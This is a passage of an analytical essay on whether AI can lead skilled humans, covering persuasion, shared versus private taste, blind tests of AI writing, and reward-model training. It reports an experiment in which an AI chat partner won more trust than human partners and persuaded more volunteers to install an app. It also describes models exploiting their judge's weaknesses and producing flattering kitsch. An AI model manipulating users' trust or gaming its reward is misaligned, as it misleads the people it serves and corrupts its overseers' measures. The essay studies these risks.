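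The campaign experiments give this some support. In one of the few that found a large effect, candidates knocked on doors themselves, and support rose by an estimated 21 points, though the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 41. But meeting in person is not enough, since canvassers who were strangers to the voters also spoke to them face to face and, close to a general election, had almost no effect.

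Romance-baiting scams are evidence against Lee's view, because the criminals also start as strangers and win people's trust almost entirely through text. Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could do the same. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Afterwards, the volunteers reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human, and one described the AI as "a very good listener". They had also sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

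Each partner then asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten of them (46 per cent) and the human partners persuaded four (18 per cent). With so few people, this difference could be luck. Chance would produce a gap at least this large between about 3 and 18 per cent of the time, depending on how many volunteers agreed to both requests. The AI and the human partners also recommended different apps. The researchers had asked the volunteers to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so neither partner had to hold the attention of someone who could stop replying.

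The staff were also much less experienced than professional criminals. The people interviewed for the study said scam operations leave the final stage, getting the money, to their most skilled staff, although some already use AI for the earlier conversations. This may be because humans are still better at the hardest part, or just because the criminals don't want to risk a large sum on an unfamiliar tool.

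Most experiments on AI persuasion measure one short conversation, but many people now consult the same AI system every day for months. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each conversation moves someone's opinion by *e* points, and that a share *r* of the accumulated change is left by the next conversation. After many conversations, the total change levels off at

*e* / (1 − *r*)

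If each conversation adds 3 points and half of the total fades before the next one, the total never exceeds 6 points. If only a tenth fades, it can approach 30. A persuader who talks to someone every day could therefore have a large effect even if each conversation had a small one.

The model assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. Claude's shrinking lead in the quiz experiment is a reason to doubt that. But the quiz was short, and Claude often argued for wrong answers. An assistant that had given someone good advice on tax and recipes for a year might keep their trust after one bad recommendation.

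Such an assistant would also avoid several obstacles that campaigns face, because its user already pays attention to it and has reasons to trust it, and it can repeat a point before the effect fades. Lee's point that an AI starts without friends applies less as people get used to relying on one.

Other limits would remain. One reader of Lee's newsletter points out that any AI would have to compete with other AIs, including many that people will use to argue for something else. Lee expects people to share what they have noticed. If a stranger asked many of a company's employees oddly specific questions, he thinks the company would soon work out what was happening and tell its staff not to answer. This is harder when an assistant advises each person in private. A user whose assistant recommends a particular pension may never learn that it recommended the same one to everybody else.

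## How far do readers agree on what good writing is?

Researchers can measure one persuader's lead over another by counting changed opinions or pounds donated, but a lead in writing is harder to measure because it exists only to the extent that readers agree on which text is better. If half the readers prefer a machine's short story and half prefer a novelist's, neither is ahead, even if every reader has a strong preference. Such disagreement may be why Narayanan used writing as his example of an intrinsic limit.

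People's judgements of quality combine *shared taste*, the part they have in common, and *private taste*, the part peculiar to each person.

### Hume's answer

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, the philosopher David Hume asked whether anything could show that one person's taste is better than another's. He noticed that people don't believe the proverb that it is pointless to argue about taste. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. He thought we treat tastes as equal only when the works being compared are close in merit.

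Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, who have good sense, practice, wide comparison, freedom from prejudice and an ability to notice small details. He illustrates the last of these with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste the same barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them. Then someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong, which shows that both men had tasted something real even though they disagreed.

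Hume admits that good critics are hard to identify, and that even they will differ because of temperament, age and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks no standard can decide between these preferences. Some of his confident verdicts have also aged badly. He thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan equal to Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby equal to Milton, yet far more people now read Bunyan than Addison.

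It matters how much of readers' disagreement would disappear with practice and attention. If practised judges come to agree, their verdict could establish that one writer is far better than another. If they don't, one writer can be far better than another only for a particular reader, or for readers with similar tastes.

### How much taste is private?

Researchers can separate private taste from carelessness by asking people to judge the same things twice. If one person likes a painting both times and another dislikes it both times, their disagreement is probably a real difference in taste.

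Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this method with 95 women, who rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Half of the women followed their own taste, and the rest guessed what other people would like. In the first group, private taste accounted for 74 per cent of the consistent variation in ratings of the artworks but only 36 per cent for the faces, leaving out differences in how generously each woman rated everything. *Beautiful nature* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, describes a similar pattern in other experiments, where people agreed most about faces, somewhat less about landscapes and very little about art or architecture.

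These findings about images may not apply to prose. The women saw each artwork for five seconds, and none of them was an art expert. An abstract painting also has no plot to follow or argument to check. Readers can more easily agree that a story contradicts itself or that a sentence makes no sense.

The classic study of prose is Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*. They asked 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, to grade 300 essays by first-year college students, without telling them what standards to use. There were nine possible grades, and 94 per cent of the essays received at least seven different ones. No essay received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31, where 1 would mean that their grades rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were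 unrelated.

When Diederich and colleagues had student essays graded, more than half of the variation in grades came from random error or individual preference. They also found a substantial core of agreement about which essays were good, and five "schools of thought" that explained most of the systematic differences between graders. Editors of published fiction would probably agree more than lawyers grading student essays without instructions. But the student essays varied widely in quality, which makes agreement easier.

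People can agree even about qualities that are hard to put into words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could convey about 1,200 concepts to each other, including some about jokes and stories. Some concepts, such as "comic voice", seem likely to remain hard for even much larger models to convey, but people showed moderate to high agreement on 76 per cent of these.

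How much readers agree depends partly on how different the texts are. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), pairs of expert annotators agreed 77 to 85 per cent of the time on which of two AI stories was better. One story in each pair came from a specially trained model and the other from a small baseline model, so the differences may often have been obvious. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a pair of stories that split seven annotators four to three, because some valued a straightforward plot and others valued deeper characters. They reached a consensus on another pair, in which one story was clearly better.

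### Two committees, one paper

Scientific peer review is a useful test of expert judgement because reviewers know the field, read closely and work from stated criteria. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees without telling the reviewers.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, from 2014. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same result for 2021. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. If they had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35 per cent.

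The two committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Even co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time when they ranked their joint papers.

Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into the paper's shared quality, the reviewer's general generosity, and an opinion specific to that reviewer and paper. Shared quality and specific opinion had almost equal variances (1.28 and 1.27), so after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from reviewers' specific opinions.

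Not all of that half is personal taste, since a busy reviewer may miss an error that another catches. Reviewers also judge novelty and rigour more than prose. The experiments therefore don't measure how far critics would agree about a novel, but they do show that experts can still disagree a lot when they have written criteria.

### Why sales are a poor substitute

Sales are an imperfect measure of writing quality because people often buy what others have bought, which can make a small initial advantage grow.

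In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this on a music website with 14,341 participants and 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Each of the others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, and the second time they listed the songs in these worlds in order of popularity, which made the counts more influential.

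In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song could do well in one world and badly in another. These differences grew when the site listed songs by popularity. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually regained their popularity. This complicates Hume's view that two thousand years of admiration is good evidence of Homer's merit, because fame may have helped to sustain the admiration. The recovery of the best songs suggests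 that merit matters too.

A book's success probably depends on reputation even more than a song's does, because reading a novel takes days and sampling a song takes minutes. An AI's book sales would therefore be weak evidence of whether it wrote better or worse than other authors. Asking people to compare texts without telling them who wrote them or what others think removes the influence of reputation, but people's own tastes still affect the result.

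### How disagreement hides a large lead

A simple model shows how private taste affects such a comparison. Suppose that each reader's rating of a text is its shared quality plus a private part, which varies between readers and texts along a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. If text A is better than text B in shared quality by some gap, the share of readers who prefer A is

Φ(gap / (*s*√2))

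Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The √2 appears because the reader's private taste affects the rating of both texts.

With no gap, half the readers prefer A. A gap of *s* raises the share to 76 per cent, and a gap of about 1.8*s* raises it to 90 per cent. Annotators in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) came close to 90 per cent, judging a human story more creative than an AI one in 88 of 100 pairs.

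We can judge how large these gaps are by comparing *s* with the variation in shared quality. The table gives the estimated share of people who would prefer the better of two items, based on the results above. For essays and papers, *s* includes carelessness and mistakes as well as private taste.

| Gap in shared quality | Faces | Conference papers | Student essays | Abstract art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
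| 1 standard deviation | 82% | 76% | 68% | 66% |
| 2 standard deviations | 97% | 92% | 83% | 80% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 98% | 92% | 89% |

An essay two standard deviations above average in shared quality is better than about 98 per cent of essays, but 17 per cent of readers would still prefer an average one. For 90 per cent of readers to prefer a student's essay to an average one, it would have to be the best of about 300. Because readers disagree, even a large difference in shared quality can produce only an ordinary majority.

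The share of readers who prefer a text is also a poor measure of very large leads. Doubling the lead from 2*s* to 4*s* raises the share only from 92 to 99.8 per cent.

Averaging many ratings removes most of the effect of private taste. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, two people's ratings of the beauty of images had a correlation of only 0.40 on average, but the average ratings from two random halves of the participants had a correlation of 0.976. Hume's joint verdict can therefore be very stable even when individual critics disagree a lot.

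This may also explain an old dispute about poetry. The critic I. A. Richards asked about 100 literature students to comment on 13 poems and concluded that each reader had reached a different verdict. According to *On Elementary Affective Decisions*, a later researcher reanalysed the responses, ran new studies with the same poems, and found statistically significant agreement on 37 of 40 rating scales. Readers can differ on almost every detail and still agree, on average, about which poems they like.

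A modest lead among individual readers can therefore look overwhelming in a competition. If 64 per cent of readers prefer the machine's story, a majority of a jury of 101 independent readers will choose it about 99.8 per cent of the time. The machine would win nearly every prize, as Stockfish wins nearly every game, but about a third of readers would still prefer the human's story.

The model is least reliable when readers fall into groups with distinct tastes, as they did in the study by Diederich and colleagues. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found two main types of reader, and the mostly non-expert type prioritized rich language and accessible text. If two equally large groups want opposite things, the vote between two texts may split evenly even though hardly any reader thinks they are equally good.

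### Does disagreement put a ceiling on quality?

The formula doesn't limit the gap in quality between two texts. Private taste determines how large that gap must be before nearly everyone notices it, but not how good a text can be. Readers who disagree about today's best novels might almost all prefer a future novel to any of them, as Hume's readers could disagree about Ovid and Horace while agreeing that Milton was better than Ogilby. The committees' failure to agree on the best conference papers doesn't rule this out, because those papers may all have been close in quality.

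A better argument for a ceiling is that readers may agree more about faults than about merits. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores for accepted papers and the number of citations those papers had received seven years later, but they did find one for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. If readers of prose are similar, removing a text's obvious faults achieves most of the improvement readers would agree on, and any further change will please some readers and annoy others.

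But citations depend partly on reputation and luck, as downloads did on the music website, and the accepted papers may have been too similar for scores to distinguish them. So the result is consistent with a ceiling on shared quality but isn't strong evidence for one. Even if there is a ceiling, these studies don't show whether the best human writers have reached it.

### Writing for a single reader

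A machine could turn private taste into an advantage by giving each reader a different text.

Suppose a machine writes nine versions of a story, all equal to a novelist's story in shared quality and as different from one another as stories by separate authors. If the machine can pick the version a particular reader will like best, that reader will prefer it to the novelist's story 90 per cent of the time, because each of the ten stories is equally likely to be the reader's favourite. The machine would do as well as a writer with a lead of 1.8*s* in shared quality, even though it has no such lead.

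That requires perfect knowledge of the reader. If the machine's predictions correlated at only 0.3 with each reader's private taste, about 63 per cent of readers would prefer its choice. In the persuasion experiments, personal details such as age and political affiliation helped AI very little, so a machine would probably need to know what the reader had enjoyed before.

*PREFINE* (2025) describes a system that uses this kind of information. Participants rated and commented on story outlines, and the system used their responses to write stories for each of them. On average, they preferred these stories to ones from the baseline methods for all four story premises tested. The study didn't compare the system with a human author who knew the same things about each reader.

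People have long written for particular readers. Hume says an orator must consider the audience's interests, opinions and prejudices, and someone writing a love letter does the same for its recipient. But a novel tailored to one reader would have a disadvantage, because readers often want to discuss a book with friends who have read the same one.

### Writing with a checkable purpose

Hume also thought we should judge a work by how well it achieves its purpose. For some writing, we can check this without asking whether anyone likes the style. For example, a manufacturer could give the instructions for a cot to 100 parents and count how many assemble it safely.

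Experts agree more when they judge writing of this kind. In *Comparative Performance of AI Models and Clinicians in Evidence-Based Cardiovascular Disease Management*, six experts rated answers to medical questions. Agreement between individual experts was 0.755 for accuracy and 0.681 for readability, where 1 is perfect. In *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials*, three experts scored patient leaflets with a standard questionnaire, and their agreement on the total score was 0.87. These figures use a slightly different statistic from the correlation of 0.31 for student essays, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

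Agreement among experts doesn't prove that a text works. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if they judged papers by the number of references. A better test of a medicine leaflet is whether patients who read it take the medicine correctly.

A clear purpose also doesn't guarantee much room for improvement. If 97 of the 100 parents already assemble the cot safely, perfect instructions could help only three more. If only 40 of 100 students can solve the problems after reading a physics textbook, there may be much more room. A machine whose textbook raised that number to 80 would have a large lead, whether or not readers agreed about its prose.

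## How does AI writing compare with that of skilled writers?

Stories and literary essays can't be tested by whether readers can use them to complete a task, such as assembling a cot. Researchers who compare AI with human writers therefore rely mostly on blind comparisons, in which readers choose the better of a human text and an AI text without being told which is which. The results have depended heavily on who the readers were and how the AI learned to write.

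In the earlier studies listed in *The Reader is the Metric*, ordinary readers tended to favour AI, while literary experts favoured professional writers. In the best-known result, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in 2024 that ordinary readers preferred AI poems to poems by Shakespeare and other famous poets. A later experiment showed that experts can prefer AI too if the model is trained differently, so the earlier results don't mean that AI can please only casual readers.

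### The same model with and without an author's books

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 famous authors, such as Kazuo Ishiguro or Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and details of what the passage should contain.

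The researchers then *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each author. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained each model to turn the descriptions back into the author's words. They left out the passages that the contestants had to imitate.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers without literary training. The table shows the estimated chance that a judge would choose ChatGPT's passage over the human one, as given in Revista Bula's *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro*.

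| Judges | Question | Instructions only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 32.0% | 74.1% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 52.5% | 80.3% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on quality, but they preferred the AI only slightly, choosing it somewhere between 52 and 63 per cent of the time by the paper's confidence interval. The paper's odds ratios make the experts' preferences look stronger. For style, it reports an odds ratio of 8.16, though experts favoured the AI passage by only 74 to 26, or 2.86 to 1. The ratio is higher because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which are the inverse, and this squares the 2.86.

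Differences in personal taste probably didn't hide a large lead here. The experts' agreement on the quality of the fine-tuned passages was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means two experts comparing the same pair made the same choice about 84 per cent of the time. So the AI's passage was better in somewhat more than half of the pairs and worse in most of the others. General readers' agreement was only 0.12, barely above chance.

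The human writers were skilled, but they were paid to imitate other authors. One later said she had been short of time and had treated it as a paid job, according to Revista Bula, although the researchers had set no time limit. Writing better than such an imitation of Ishiguro is much easier than writing better than Ishiguro himself. The closest comparison with the authors' own work was informal. In Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, the journalist and novelist Vauhini Vara describes creative-writing students who preferred fine-tuned models' imitations of Junot Díaz, Sigrid Nunez and Tony Tulathimutte to the originals, or couldn't tell them apart.

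### Other blind comparisons

Several smaller or looser tests have compared AI with published writers. *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, used human stories from literary journals. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) used a story by the novelist Alberto Moravia. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a contest on his blog, which PC Gamer described in *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, and the New York Times published a quiz in March 2026. For non-fiction, *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) compares articles by an AI system with human data journalism.

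| Test | AI | Human writers | Length | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bot or not* | ChatGPT 4.0 | authors of three journal stories | short stories | about 1,500 or more American adults | higher ratings for AI |
| Lawrence | AI models | well-known fantasy authors | about 350 words | 964 voters | higher ratings for AI |
| Farrell | ChatGPT-4o | Moravia | short stories | 20 readers | slightly higher ratings for AI |
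| New York Times | Claude | various published authors | short passages | more than 86,000 readers | 54% preferred AI |
| *Data Journalist Agent* | an AI system called Data2Story | data journalists | articles | 53 reviewers | 39 preferred AI, 13 human, 1 tie |

The New York Times quiz is the largest of these tests and one of the least reliable. Claude chose the human passages and wrote its own versions of them, and mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, complains that some of the human samples weren't especially good. Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment", though he accepts that most people probably think well-prompted AI prose reads better. Even taken at face value, the quiz's 54 per cent result is equivalent to an Elo lead of only 28 points.

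The data journalism result is stronger, at 74 per cent, but only part of it concerns prose. The AI's biggest advantage was in transparency, because the system recorded where each sentence came from. The AI's articles only matched the human ones in the genre that depended most on visual design.

Most of the fiction tests used models that are now old. Readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's 60 to 63 per cent of the time, so later models may also do better against humans. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) tested short drama scripts from a system based on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. A professional screenwriter sometimes preferred them to the human originals, while other practitioners thought they still fell short. But there were only five readers, two of whom had co-written the paper.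 Nobody appears to have published a blind contest between skilled writers and the latest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why experts and ordinary readers disagree

The judges in the fine-tuning experiment had to explain their choices. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found that general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity, organisation and whether a passage moved them, while experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and whether the imagery and sentence structure served the meaning.

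The two groups can therefore rate the same sentence differently. If a story says that a widow felt a deep sadness as she folded her husband's shirts, the meaning is clear, but an experienced reader may prefer to see her fold the shirts without being told how she felt. Experts disliked this kind of over-explained emotion, along with worn-out metaphors, in the passages from models that hadn't been fine-tuned.

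A metaphor also seems clichéd only to readers who have met it often. Experts were less likely to choose passages that Pangram, an AI-detection program, rated as obviously machine-made, but general readers were much less sensitive to this. If AI prose becomes more common, general readers may tire of the same habits, and their ratings of a model could fall even if its writing doesn't change.

The experts' taste isn't a neutral standard either. Creative-writing programmes teach particular virtues, and the expert judges were also the human contestants. That may have helped the humans, so the experts' preference for the fine-tuned passages is more impressive.

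### What a label changes

All these comparisons hid who wrote each text, and readers often rate the same text differently when they think they know. Sears and Weisberg told half of their readers that a person had written the story and half that ChatGPT had, whether or not it was true. Readers rated stories higher when told a person wrote them, even though they rated the stories ChatGPT had written higher than those people had written. When other participants had to guess which of two stories a person had written, they did no better than chance. People who knew a lot about AI guessed better, but those who knew a lot about fiction didn't.

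Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, studied the same bias in 556 people and 13 AI models, using passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them. But in *Know Your Author* (2026), labels did not reliably change the average ratings of two short, uplifting AI stories, though the study was too small to rule out a slight penalty overall. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label. In the whole sample, 14 per cent of readers couldn't remember the label.

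Some readers value a story partly because another person experienced something and chose to tell them about it, so the label effect is not only prejudice. A memoir of surviving a shipwreck, for example, loses most of its value if nobody lived through the shipwreck. This limit on AI writing is intrinsic because better prose can't remove it, but it matters much less for a detective novel and hardly at all for a cookery column.

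### Why short passages say little about novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues used short passages partly because the models of the time couldn't keep a long story coherent. They argue, correctly, that a passage still shows the voice and style that a writer must sustain throughout a book. But an 80,000-word novel contains about 180 passages of that length, and readers can see many faults only by reading them together. If a model contradicts itself once every 5,000 words, the novel would contain sixteen contradictions, but at most about one short passage in eleven would contain one. A reader may also enjoy a striking simile the first time it appears and find it annoying by the tenth.

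Short passages also leave out much of what people admire in novels. If a character tells a small lie in chapter 2 that ruins her in chapter 20, no short passage can show how well the author prepared for her ruin.

Research on longer AI fiction doesn't yet show how it compares with the work of good novelists. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) tests stories of 20 and 100 pages, but AI models scored them and people checked only a sample of the models' judgements. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated ten AI-generated books from five passages each and agreed very little. *AutoFiction* comes closer to a fair test by collecting readers' comments on 41 complete AI books, but a fair test would also have to include books by good novelists.

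Book sales give some indirect evidence. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examines 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon and finds that books with substantial AI text make up a smaller share of sales than of titles. This could mean that readers like them less, or that their authors have fewer established fans.

### Training without a final score

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human text. Developers then train it to write what people want, and for this they need something to replace the win or loss that guides a chess program. They often use a *reward model*, a second AI model that scores texts. People compare pairs of texts, and the reward model learns scores *r* that fit their choices:

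chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models this way on 43,827 pairs of stories, using preferences drawn from Reddit.

The developers then adjust the writing model to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. Ideally, the adjusted model's probability for each text is the original probability multiplied by e^(*r*/*β*), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where *r* is the text's score and *β* is the strength of the penalty.

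This can make a model's writing nearly uniform even when readers' preference is mild. Suppose a model ends half its stories with a reconciliation and half with a parting, and 60 per cent of readers prefer the reconciliation. The difference between the two scores is then about 0.41. If *β* is 0.1, the trained model will end 98 per cent of its stories with a reconciliation, although 40 per cent of readers prefer a parting.

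AI prose shows signs of sameness. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that training after the first stage makes models' stories more predictable. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon read stories, news articles and opinion pieces by AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and named the right company 98 per cent of the time.

The model may also learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, an AI judge preferred the story from the model that reasons before it writes in 59 of 60 pairs, but those stories won only 55 per cent of human readers' votes. The AI judge in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) favoured AI stories, although it was not told who had written them. Training a model to score well with such a judge could make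 its writing less appealing to people.

Human judges can also be swayed by flattering writing. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) compares ten winning stories from a flash-fiction website with GPT-4o stories on the same premises. Readers recognised the AI stories as kitsch, even when they preferred them. If developers collected only the readers' preferences, they would train the reward model to give kitsch high scores.

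Chess results don't depend on anyone's approval, so a program can keep training on them without learning to flatter anyone. Developers of writing models have to improve the judge that scores the writing as well as the model that produces it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) gives a prompt that instructs Claude Opus 4.1 to write a detailed critique of each story before scoring it, and not to appreciate clichés or explicit philosophical musings. Another approach, cited in *StoryScope* (2026), improved the longer stories of small models by using human stories as reference points for the rewards.

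Some qualities of writing should be easier to train than others, because a reward model can't learn a consistent standard from experts who don't share one. In the studies that Spangher and colleagues collected, experts' agreement was 0.66 on a story's theme and 0.48 on its ending, but only 0.27 on exposition.

### Do the remaining faults show an intrinsic limit?

Writers have made similar complaints about AI fiction for years. *Fabula* (2026) lists repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable endings with a moral. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that human stories were less predictable than AI stories but more coherent.

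Fine-tuning the same GPT-4o on one author's books largely removed the clichés in short passages, so they came mainly from how developers had trained the model rather than from an intrinsic limit. Fine-tuning the model and generating enough raw text for a novel typically cost $81. Pangram flagged 97 per cent of passages from models without fine-tuning as AI-generated, but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, clichés explained about a sixth of the link between looking AI-generated and losing the experts' votes, and afterwards they explained almost none of it.

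Some of the fine-tuned model's success may come from the writers it imitated. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that it hadn't copied passages word for word, but *StoryScope* cites later research in which fine-tuning on literature made models reproduce text they had memorised. If a model writes well only after training on Atwood's complete works, that doesn't show it could invent a style as good as hers.

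Lack of experience is a different obstacle, one that limits what a model knows. Someone who has spent ten years on a fishing boat knows things about the work that nobody has written down, so a model can't learn them from books. Novelists who write about unfamiliar lives have the same problem. They reduce it by visiting places and interviewing people, and an AI system could do at least the interviews.

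Whether AI can find something worth writing about is harder to judge, because most of these experiments didn't test it. In the fine-tuning experiment, both sides received a detailed description of what an author had already written. Claude wrote versions of existing passages for the New York Times, and in the kitsch study GPT-4o took its premises from the winning stories. Humans had supplied the idea each time, so the experiments mainly compared execution. Choosing a subject that nobody knew they wanted to read about may be the larger part of a great writer's achievement, and blind tests of short passages barely measure that ability.

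### What would dramatically superhuman writing look like?

An essay on the Booker Prizes website imagines an AI novel that enters the competition under a pseudonym and wins. Such a win would be remarkable, but it would show only that one jury ranked the novel slightly ahead of the others. A program that wrote a thousand novels and entered the best one would also have had more chances to produce a winner than any human.

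People may not know whether an AI-written story has already won a literary prize. In 2026, readers accused the author of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize's winning entry of using AI. The Commonwealth Foundation investigated and said it was satisfied that he hadn't, according to Prospect's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*. Similar accusations followed the Caine Prize in October. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* reports that the author's agency says the story is his own work and that the organisers are still investigating. Since AI use hasn't been confirmed in either case, neither prize is evidence of what AI can do.

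In a better test, leading novelists and an AI system would write complete novels on subjects of their own choosing. Several hundred experienced readers would each read one novel by a human and one by the AI, without being told which was which. If 90 per cent preferred the AI's novel, and this held across many pairs of novels, it would be reasonable to call the AI dramatically superhuman at writing novels. A 90 per cent preference rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 380 points, which is still much smaller than Stockfish's lead over Carlsen. Asking the readers again a year later would show whether their preferences had lasted.

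No study has shown anything close to this. The experts' 58 per cent preference for AI writing came from comparing short passages with those of writers who were imitating someone else. But that figure was for a 2024 model, and it had been 19 per cent before fine-tuning, so it gives little reason to think AI has reached a ceiling. An inexpensive next step would be to repeat the experiment with a current model and compare its passages with the famous authors' own.

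## Does a small lead in each task add up to a large advantage?

An AI that writes or forecasts only slightly better than the best people can also work all night, run as thousands of copies and do many other jobs. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will lead skilled people only slightly at most kinds of work, whether these small leads add up to a large advantage depends mostly on whether the AI's mistakes coincide and what tools its rivals have.

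### Many contests instead of one

If a side wins each contest with probability *p*, then after *n* independent contests its wins exceed its losses by an average of

*n*(2*p* − 1)

Luck typically moves this figure by about √*n* in either direction. A side that wins 60 per cent of contests is on average 20 ahead after 100, give or take about 10, and it is ahead about 97 per cent of the time. A side that wins only 51 per cent needs about 10,000 contests to have a similar chance of being ahead.

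People rarely get 10,000 attempts at anything, but AI is fast and cheap enough to make them. According to Astral Codex Ten, a forecast from human superforecasters takes weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars, so only a few institutions buy them, and only for a few very important questions. The AI forecast about the common cold took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, $20,000 would pay for 2,500 forecasts, including many on questions too minor to justify hiring a person. Even an AI that only matched the best humans could therefore improve many decisions.

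Developers can add to this advantage by running copies of a trained model on as many computers as they can afford, whereas training a great mathematician takes decades and produces only one. *ai is not normal technology* gives the hypothetical example of a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working together at machine speed.

Breadth matters most when a project needs many skills and a single failure ruins it. Suppose bringing a medical device to market takes ten steps, from designing the circuit to applying for approval. A team with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step has about a 35 per cent chance of completing the project. If the chance at each step rises to 95 per cent, the chance of completing the project rises to about 60 per cent. A human company can get the same breadth by hiring ten specialists, but the specialists have to spend time explaining their work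 to one another.

### When mistakes coincide

The 97 per cent figure assumes that the result of each contest is independent of the others. Suppose instead that an AI's method suits some years better than others. The AI wins 75 per cent of contests in good years and 45 per cent in bad years, and the two kinds of year are equally common. It still wins 60 per cent on average. The table compares its chance of being ahead at the end of a year with what that chance would be if the results were independent.

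| | After 1 contest | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 60%, independently | 60% | 97% | almost 100% |
| Wins 75% in good years and 45% in bad years | 60% | 57% | 50% |
| Wins 51%, independently, because rivals have nearly the same tools | 51% | 54% | 98% |

Extra contests make the AI more likely to finish ahead in a good year and behind in a bad one, so they don't protect it from bad years.

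Copies of the same model are especially likely to make the same mistakes. If 101 copies answer a question independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right no more often than a single copy.

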